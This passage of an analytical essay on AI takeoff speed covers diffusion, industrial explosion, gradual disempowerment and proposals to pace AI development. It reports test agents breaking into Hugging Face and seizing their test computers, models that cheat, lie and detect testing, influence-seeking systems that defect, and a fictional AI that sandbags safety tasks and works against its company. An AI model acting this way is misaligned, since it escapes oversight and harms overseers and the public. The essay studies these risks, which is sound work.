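Even if Amodei is right about the rate, each treatment could take as long to develop as it does now. He expects researchers to make many of the discoveries in parallel, which raises their number without shortening any single project. Suppose laboratories started ten times as many projects a year from 2030, and each took eight years to produce a treatment. Patients would see no difference until 2038, when the number of new treatments a year would jump tenfold. A fixed delay only postpones a sudden change. The change would become gradual if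 some projects took three years and others twenty.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They argue that a technology has to pass through four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as AI code editors, which must be reliable as well as capable. Individuals adopt the products as they learn to use them. Finally, organisations, laws and social norms adapt, which often requires many people to agree.

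Narayanan and Kapoor compare the last stage to the electrification of factories. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor saved fairly little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. Some institutions adapt even more slowly. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

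Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they compare it to electricity and expect it to have profound effects on work. They expect these effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they advise readers not to change their minds because of one disappointing model or one breakthrough. When forecasters who expect superintelligence soon asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025".

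A past forecast gives some support for treating capability and social change separately. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it suggests that someone can predict AI capabilities well and still misjudge their effects on society.

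How quickly society and the economy follow depends mainly on whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of these obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. This is true of a law or a hospital's procedures, but a more capable AI could draft new procedures, train staff and test a product's reliability. Their argument is therefore stronger for obstacles that require people's consent than for those that require only work. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

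In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound but limited, because we would expect a slow start both from a technology that spreads slowly throughout and from one that speeds up once it clears its bottlenecks.

### What the adoption figures measure

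Narayanan matches a different kind of evidence to each stage. Benchmarks test methods, and "uplift" studies test whether a product helps people do something better. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the final adaptation. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence only of progress in methods. For example, passing the bar exam doesn't show that an AI can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

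In the slides, which date from before September 2025, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI is 25% more productive. The estimate is hours of use multiplied by a presumed benefit, and does not show that the gain appeared in national statistics.

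If people used AI in every working hour and still got 25% more done per hour, productivity would rise by 25% and then level off. Wider use alone could not produce the runaway growth of a singularity. Faster growth would require AI to add much more to each hour's output, or to work without people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

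The figure for reasoning models also shows how quickly an obstacle can disappear. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched users to a reasoning model automatically instead of relying on a menu that people had ignored, and use rose dramatically. Doctors' use of AI for diagnosis faces different obstacles, including malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation.

All these figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they are a baseline for judging later growth and may badly understate AI use in late 2026.

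### Many local bursts

National averages can also hide sudden changes in particular industries. The economist Noah Smith argues that a technology usually spreads once it is useful enough to buy, and that productivity then rises very fast for a fairly short time in the places that adopt it. He describes the results as many little local singularities, and cites a 2024 study of electrification by Fiszbein and colleagues and a 2005 study by Bartel of machines with built-in information technology.

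Coding at Anthropic looks like a burst of this kind. In just over a year, Claude went from writing very little of the company's merged code to writing most of it, and its share cannot rise much further. But Anthropic is an unusual adopter, because it makes the tool and employs people who know how to use it.

Many bursts can add up to a soft or a hard change, depending on how closely they follow one another. For example, an economy might have 100 industries of equal size, each of which doubles its output within a year of adopting AI. If the industries adopt it one after another over 50 years, total output grows by an average of about 1.4% a year. If they all adopt it within five years, total output grows by an average of about 15% a year. Each industry changes just as suddenly in both cases, but the economy as a whole changes abruptly only in the second.

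Past inventions tended to spread the bursts out, because an electric motor and a computer are useful for different things. A general AI system could bring them closer together by improving at many kinds of work at once, but differences in law, safety and the need for physical labour would still keep them from coinciding. Smith's argument helps to explain how life could change suddenly for one profession after another while national statistics moved slowly, but it can't be used to predict how long the whole sequence would last.

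### A series of transformations

Researchers at Google DeepMind have suggested a similar sequence on a larger scale. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider the path from AI at the level of a median person to artificial superintelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They write that if progress keeps accelerating, there might be a series of transformations across science and technology rather than one great change when human-level AI arrives. They also accept that Narayanan and Kapoor's slower picture could be right.

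AI would keep getting cheaper even if it stopped getting smarter, which is one reason to expect a series. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. They use the term "cognitive industrialization" for this shift, in which work that only the richest companies can afford becomes available to almost anyone.

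As prices fell, Smith's local bursts would start at different times. A research project worth $250,000 to its sponsor would become worth automating in the sixth year, but one worth $1,000 would not until the tenth. The second clock would therefore run for a decade after the first had stopped.

This forecast extends recent trends a long way. If costs fell only twofold a year, the billion-dollar task would still cost about $1 million after ten years. Genewein and colleagues also note that useful work might come to require larger models, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders keep trying to outspend each other. Companies might devote much of the new computing power to AI research, leaving less for everyone else.

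They expect the tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Like Kelly and Amodei, they think even a very capable AI would have to wait for experiments. Heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely enough to skip testing it.

Politics could slow the sequence or speed it up. A serious accident might lead governments to cap AI development, even if further progress were affordable and technically possible. But economic and military rivalry would push governments to move faster, since a country that held back might lose ground to others.

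### Machines that build machines

Most of these delays are longest when people do the adopting and building. For instance, OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, to help it use AI to give individual farmers advice on pesticides. Skilled engineers are scarce, so this kind of help spreads slowly. If AI could do the engineers' job, OpenAI could offer this help to every customer at once.

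AI might also avoid the slow reorganisation of existing firms. Genewein and colleagues discuss fully automated corporations made up of many AI agents. Such a company would have no old routines to change and could take customers from rivals still adapting. But it would need permits, suppliers and buyers, so it would gain most in lightly regulated businesses that sell digital products.

Factories and robots are a harder problem. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" in three phases. First, AI directs human workers, which requires no advanced robots. Next, autonomous machines build more machines like themselves. Finally, factories assemble products with atomic precision.

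Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that copying requires no new ideas. Twice as many robots, with twice the materials and energy, can build twice as many robots, whereas software researchers have to find a new improvement each time.

Growth of this kind would be easy to overlook for most of its course. Suppose robot-run factories start with output equal to 0.1% of the rest of the world's industrial output, and their output keeps doubling while the rest stays constant. It would reach about 13% of the rest after seven doublings and overtake it after ten. If each doubling took a year, the robot factories would remain a minor industry for about seven years and overtake the rest about three years later. If each took a week, a possibility Davidson and MacAskill consider, the whole process would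 take ten weeks.

Bacteria can copy themselves in less than an hour, so rapid replication is physically possible. But bacteria are tiny and grow where their food is already at hand, while a robot factory would have to copy its whole supply chain, including mines and chip plants. If robots could make every robot part except the chips, their numbers could grow only as fast as the chip supply. Automating 90% of production would increase output greatly but not explosively, for the same reason that the worker in the earlier example gains only tenfold.

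*Toward deep automation* adds that machines could make more machines without hordes of robots building robots. People in production mostly see, think and use their hands, often alongside specialised equipment. AI could take over these roles using the equipment already in place, which would be quicker than building a new industry around humanoid robots. This would speed up the early phases, but new mines and power stations would still take time to build.

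Limited natural resources would eventually stop the growth. A year of weekly doublings would multiply the number of robots by more than four quadrillion, so weekly doubling could continue for only a few months. Governments could end it sooner by refusing land or permits. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states might have an advantage here, and whether such a state could win the industrial race even after losing the race to AGI.

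The first phase would give the earliest evidence on whether the third clock can run fast. If AI-directed workers built factories and power stations in months instead of years, physical bottlenecks would slow change less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If building times hardly changed even with very capable AI in charge, weekly doubling would look far less plausible, and the physical world would probably change over decades.

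## Is a gradual change safer, and can it be chosen?

If hospitals, factories and power stations changed slowly, people would have time to respond to a takeoff. Many writers on AI see that time as the main reason to prefer a gradual change.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge said he saw many reasons for hope if the Singularity came as a soft takeoff, and he referred his audience to Kurzweil and Moravec for those reasons. He found it hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he compared to a natural disaster. The only warning signs might be like those before an avalanche or an earthquake, and rational planning might be impossible. He imagined it starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a company's marketing coup, or as the chaotic climax of a military arms race. In each case, the people responsible would have little time, and perhaps little reason, to consult anyone.

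### What people could do with the time

A slow takeoff would probably produce warnings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) grants that the economic damage was minimal but argues that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. On the podcast ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun said the attack had changed the minds of people in the media who used to dismiss such risks as speculation. If a takeoff lasted only a hundred hours, agents able to do far worse might exist two days after the first break-in.

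Time also helps researchers correct mistakes, provided they have suitable systems to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or manipulate people significantly. He compares studying their dangers then to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. A soft takeoff would give researchers years with such systems, though that would not guarantee a solution. In three public lectures in November 2026, Christiano warned that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly.

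If the change were gradual, legislatures, courts and regulators could adapt as it happened. Power might also stay spread among many companies and countries, because each would have rivals with systems nearly as good as its own. If one misused its AI or lost control of it, the others could resist.

### Could one project still dominate?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) challenges the claim that power would stay spread out. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's view that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

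Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have outranked the entire world of 1910 in war by about 400 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger chess player wins about 90% of the time. If so, a 30-year lead in the industrial era would have been enough to conquer everyone else. If progress goes 10 times faster, the equivalent lead is three years, and if it goes 100 times faster, about four months. Technology projects often have leads of that length.

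A project could build such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined if it used everything others published and kept its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also doubted that rivals could easily pool their research against the leader, because he thought AI progress depended on a few talented people talking face to face.

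Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose rivals gain 100 ideas a year, mostly from public research, and the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If public research then speeds up tenfold, rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that nobody else knows.

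If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and shrinks the gap in seconds. How fast the lead shrinks depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own work. If the share is 10%, the lead shrinks rapidly. Kokotajlo thought 30% of the strategically important research would probably be enough for one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

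He still believes that shorter leads become decisive as progress speeds up. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company doesn't need to fight a government if it can take it over from inside, through lobbying and other political work that AI makes more effective.

The leads of 2026 look too short to be decisive. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. For a six-month lead to equal 30 years of ordinary progress, technology would have to advance at 60 times its old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models was about twice the old pace, and technology as a whole has not sped up nearly so much. But some of the secrecy Kokotajlo's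 argument requires already exists. Anthropic withholds details of its research speed-up, and companies work with models they have not released.

### Failure that nobody can date

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, but he did not think that made it safe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described how people might lose control over the course of years without any AI suddenly seizing power.

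Machine learning works best on goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign can use it to find the message that makes Bob vote for Alice, because votes can be counted. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, since no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano fears that AI will improve people's ability to do the first kind of task far more than the second. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce recorded complaints by hiding their failures. For a while people would notice and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to understand. They would be getting richer, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

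His second scenario ends abruptly. Developers train many systems and keep those that perform well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also perform well, because good behaviour is the best way for it to gain influence. Such systems stay useful until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a large cyberattack might then cause such a failure, and the influence-seeking systems would have no further reason to cooperate.

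A soft takeoff might not give people the warnings that make it attractive. Christiano points out that if developers deal well with small failures, medium-sized ones may never occur. Voters and governments would then see nothing alarming enough to justify expensive precautions until a large failure happened.

None of this makes a hard takeoff preferable. Christiano thinks faster progress makes both problems worse, and in a very fast takeoff they would arise inside one laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face also suggests medium-sized warnings do occur. In his 2026 lectures, he said the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents took control of the computers running their test but did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely.

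### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's second scenario requires AI systems that seek influence. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues drop that requirement in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on people to function. AI could remove that dependence in all three, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

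The process starts in the economy, where companies replace workers with AI because competitors that do so have lower costs. Wages become a smaller share of income, and producers cater more to whoever receives the rest. Suppose an economy's yearly income is 100 and workers receive 60. If income grows tenfold and the workers' share falls to 6%, they still receive 60. They are no poorer, but through their spending they now direct only 6% of the economy instead of most of it.

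Culture changes as people get more of their news, stories, arguments and companionship from AI. Ideas used to need human minds to spread, so an idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can invent, test and pass on ideas much faster than people can, and an idea can spread among them whether or not it is good for people. People who spend much of the day talking to AI may also object less to its growing role.

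States have had to listen to citizens because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxes AI companies and automates its army and administration needs its citizens much less. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many depend little on their citizens' taxes and give them little say.

Each change also makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might ask the state to protect wages, but the state would depend on AI companies for revenue and fear falling behind other countries. Rich companies could pay for lobbying and the media that shape what voters want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues conclude that making each AI system obedient would not be enough to prevent this, because it could happen without anyone intending it.

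However, people would still have votes, property and legal rights, and AI advisers loyal to their users could warn them. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. Citizens who secured part-ownership of AI early might likewise keep their influence after their labour had lost its value. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to leaving a slow takeoff unmanaged than to slowness itself. Time is most useful early, while employers and governments still need people and cannot easily ignore them.

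### Smooth change can be too fast

A takeoff can also be gradual in the mathematical sense and still happen too fast for anyone to respond. Astral Codex Ten compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart differ little in height but the slope is still dangerous to ski down.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. If some measure of AI capability follows a smooth curve and doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the two years that a legislature might need to pass a law. If the doubling time falls to two months, the curve is still smooth, but the measure grows about 4,000-fold in the same two years.

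A warning helps only if people can respond before the danger arrives, and the events of 2026 show that companies can respond faster than governments. Companies changed some of their practices within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. In September, Amodei estimated that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers. His estimate may be wrong, but if it is right, a law that took two years to pass would come at least a year after a swarm could have gained that ability.

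Smith, writing at Noahpinion, points out that nobody counts AI's rapid improvement at mathematics since 2023 as an intelligence explosion. He therefore doubts that an explosion would be obviously more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way, or even distinguishable from it.

One advantage of smooth progress over a sudden jump is that people can extrapolate the trend and prepare. A legislature could pass a law now that takes effect automatically when AI reaches a certain level of capability. This works only if evaluators can measure that level reliably, and METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret Anthropic's data.

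### Can people keep up by becoming more capable?

Vinge thought there were very good arguments against trying to ban research. He hoped instead to make a soft takeoff more likely through intelligence amplification, the use of computers and biology to make people more capable. Thousands of researchers were already working on this in 2005. He admitted that amplification might not slow the transition, but thought it would help researchers keep up as events approached the runaway stage. The internet could also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and give advice.

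His friend Mike Gannis objected that people are the wrong place to start, because evolution has left them with millions of years of "bloody baggage", impulses that may be suicidal in present circumstances. Engineers who design a machine from scratch could leave those impulses out. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

Vinge accepted all but the last part of the objection. To reduce the danger, he proposed that governments encourage public research, since nobody could prevent the military from working in secret, and that as many people as possible benefit. He thought humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, so enlisting more people would be safer than improving a few individuals.

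Gannis's confidence in machines looks less justified now. Developers train modern AI on human writing, rather than designing it from nothing, and then reward it for good results. Christiano says that these methods produce models that cheat and lie to get high scores. Amplifying human intelligence has kept researchers involved, as Vinge wanted, but it has also made the takeoff faster. An AI that helps a researcher write code amplifies the researcher's intelligence, and according to METR most of the current acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI, mainly through help of this kind.

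### OpenAI's case for an early start

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described another way to get a slower takeoff. In it, Altman argued that the safest course was to reach AGI soon and then improve it slowly, because waiting would let more unused chips accumulate (a "hardware overhang") and lead to a larger jump. He also thought that coordination would be easier if AGI came soon, and that releasing a series of imperfect systems would let society adapt to each one.

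The obvious criticism of this plan is that it speeds up development, leaving researchers less time to work on safety. The plan also assumes that the supply of chips grows at much the same rate whether or not AI succeeds. If the world's computing power for AI would have grown 1.5-fold a year without exciting products, there would be about 8 times as much after five years. But AI attracts investment, and the actual stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would multiply it by about 390 in five years. Companies would already be using those chips, so the plan does remove the idle ones. But if somebody then discovered a much better algorithm, it could run on 390 times the original computing power instead of 8 times.

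We can't know how many chips companies would have built if OpenAI had waited. The early releases did give the public and politicians several years of experience with AI, which was part of Altman's purpose. But nobody can choose an early start again, and the slow improvement that was supposed to follow now requires deliberate restraint. Altman had expected this, and wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast their computing power grew.

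### The calls to pace development

In July 2026, a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier," called for that kind of restraint. Most of its signatories did not want AI to stop. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

Amodei's September essay made the idea prominent. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly agents could behave. He proposed that companies first let in embedded evaluators, outside experts with almost the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He believed that an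 extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation at the end of November. The legislation would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and set safety conditions for further advances. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects the technology to bring great benefits.

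The speed limit applies directly to the loop of AI improving AI. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build its successors, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, with an exception for safety research.

A waiting period would have little effect at first and more as the loop sped up. If each generation of models doubled software efficiency and training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 doublings a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Vinge's hard takeoff of a hundred hours is shorter than any of these waits, so a company that obeyed the rule could not go through several generations in that time. It could still make one very large jump, or improve a model without training a new one. Even with a 90-day wait, four doublings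 would be a 16-fold gain in a year, compared with the threefold annual gain of recent years.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, makes the same complaint in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), saying that nothing in the proposals would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulators do not know how to tell which models are dangerous, so official approval might only make dangerous work look respectable. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam criticises the plan from the opposite side. He argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who would control it, and that the rules would protect established companies from new ones.

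### What companies and governments have done

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that the company also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In September he hoped for a year or two, which would be about nine to seventeen times as long.

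Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman said he agreed with Amodei and promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". OpenAI had already paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. It later published a measure of progress based on how well its models predict text and, Zvi Mowshowitz reports, suggested that the measure could help pace development. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

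These steps depend on the companies' goodwill. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praises Amodei's essay but notes that the one federal bill Anthropic has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, though its support for a bill along the lines of Amodei's essay would prove him wrong.

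A company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects this pressure to grow. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month, but a competitor that had fully automated its research might gain several months' worth of progress during the same pause. Companies also cannot simply agree to slow down together, because competition law limits what rivals may arrange. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise them on the antitrust risks in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

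Rodriguez compares two kinds of rule that could bind every company. Under a system of checkpoints, a company stops when a model shows a dangerous ability and continues only after proving that it can control the model, so the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem. But checkpoints depend on good tests. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and its testers told OpenAI they could not say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway.

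A limit on the computing power used to train a model would not rely on such tests. But it would restrict hardware, and software keeps improving. If software efficiency kept tripling each year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of 27 times as much computing power. To hold capability constant, a government would have to lower the limit steadily, and it would need to know how fast software was improving. On ChinaTalk, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

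Some American politicians want stricter measures than either kind of rule. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced development until federal regulations exist. Sanders compared the situation to a car racing towards a cliff and said the driver should hit the brakes.

### Christiano's case for slowing down now

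Christiano made the risk sound more immediate in his lectures than in his earlier writing. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, so that a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the American military.

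He thinks the chance of a takeover is "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes precautions will make it much lower, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. In an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. He put the risk of losing control during that year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

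Christiano's estimates are personal judgements, since he says that no model or set of past cases supports a particular number. They deserve some weight because he knows the subject well and has not always predicted disaster. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself. He says his main forecasting error has been to expect slower progress than occurred. Two recent developments changed his mind about speed, METR's report on Anthropic and how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science.

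Christiano's argument for slowing down now, rather than once the danger is obvious, depends on security. Suppose a company builds a superhuman model in 2027 and decides not to use it. Spies might steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or employees might leak the methods behind it. The company would then be in a close race with someone less cautious, and waiting would become too risky. Christiano also doubts that current methods of assessing risk would reveal a problem in time. He would therefore slow down now and use the delay to build the security and institutions that a later, more important stop would need.

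Better security and a working inspection system do not require a superhuman model. This answers the common objection that a slowdown should wait until AI is close to dangerous, because only then will researchers know what to study. The answer is weaker for alignment research, which does benefit from more capable systems, though Amodei thinks today's models are already good enough for years of useful work.

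### Does pacing only postpone the explosion?

Smith thinks that only a complete halt to AI progress, not a slowdown, could prevent an intelligence explosion. If AI sets one off when it reaches a certain level, slowing progress by half would move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Vinge wrote in 1993 that laws against such machines merely ensure that someone else gets them first. Smith is slightly more hopeful, believing that frightened governments could slow AI down but not stop it. He also expects alignment research to fall behind once the explosion begins, because the superintelligent AI would then decide its own alignment.

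The value of a two-year delay depends on how much work researchers still need to do. If making AI safe takes three more years and the explosion would otherwise come in two, halving the pace gives them four, which is enough. If the work takes ten years, the delay achieves little. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Smith's calculation also leaves out rules that would apply during the explosion. A waiting period between generations of AI would lengthen the explosion itself, as long as companies and governments enforced it when breaking it was most tempting.

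Huang rejected Amodei's call, and he would have commercial reasons to do so whatever he thought of the risk, since Nvidia sells the chips that faster development depends on. President Trump's objection is about rivalry between countries. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to support a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump did sign an accord with six technology companies at the end of September. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and outside auditors.

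Trump's argument is strongest against a slowdown that only American companies join. Amodei takes it seriously and wants to preserve the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and guarding models against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But a country that races ahead with poor security may still lose its lead if a rival steals what it builds. A race also raises the chance of a hard takeoff at the climax of an arms race, one of the routes Vinge describes.

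China's leaders have not welcomed the idea either. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. "AI 2040", a plan by Kokotajlo and his co-authors that Lawfare discussed with him, proposes a way to address this distrust. The United States and China would make their AI research so transparent to each other that neither had to race for fear of what the other might be hiding. So far, the two governments have taken the much smaller step of setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

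## How do the two predictions relate to utopia and dystopia?

How long a change lasts and whether it is good are separate questions, though people who want to slow AI down usually hope that a slower change will end better. Writers have imagined all four combinations. Kurzweil expects a gradual singularity that makes life far better. In gradual disempowerment, people would slowly lose their influence. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, describes a sudden change with two possible endings, one disastrous and one mostly happy.

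In the table, a change counts as sudden if superintelligence arrives within about a year after AI can replace the best programmers. This is a much looser standard than Vinge's hundred hours.

| Speed | Mostly good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Slowdown ending of the 2027 scenario: superintelligence after 13 months, then prosperity, with control of the AI unsettled | Race ending of the same scenario: superintelligence after 9 months, then extinction in 2030 |
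| Gradual | Kurzweil's merger of people and machines by 2045 | Gradual disempowerment |

"Good" and "bad" are crude labels for these outcomes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* disputes the common view that the outcome is all-or-nothing and depends only on whether developers align AI. CFG, a European think tank, sorts its five AI scenarios by speed and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. Concentration also affects how good an outcome is, since a rich world with a handful of rulers might benefit mainly them.

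### Kurzweil's merger

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects tiny machines in the blood and brain to prevent disease and link people's minds to computers. The artificial part of a person's thinking would start small and keep growing while the biological part stayed the same, until most thought was artificial. People could then live as long as they liked.

Kurzweil finds this future attractive partly because it is slow. He accepts that a perfect copy of his brain would not be him, since he could meet it. But people with brain implants remain themselves, and he argues that someone whose brain changed a little at a time would survive every step and therefore the whole process. The result could be physically identical to the copy, so the argument works only if a mind's history helps determine whose mind it is, which philosophers disagree about. Anyone who thinks history matters in this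 way has a reason to prefer a gradual merger to a quick upload, even if both are equally safe.

Kurzweil discusses dangers, including engineered diseases and self-copying machines. He also expects the benefits to reach almost everyone, because new technologies start out expensive and unreliable and then become cheap, as mobile phones did. But people can choose not to buy a cheap phone, and merging with machines might be harder to refuse. If people who merged could think a million times faster than those who refused, those who refused might lose any real part in the economy or in politics.

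### One fast course with two endings

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, Agent-4, by September 2027. Its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. For example, adding random noise to some copies makes them better at certain safety tasks, as if they had been trying to do those tasks badly. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

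A committee of company leaders and officials then votes 6–4, to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and to slow down in the other, so two people changing their minds would switch the endings. If the company keeps using Agent-4, it designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in mid-2030 an AI descended from it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

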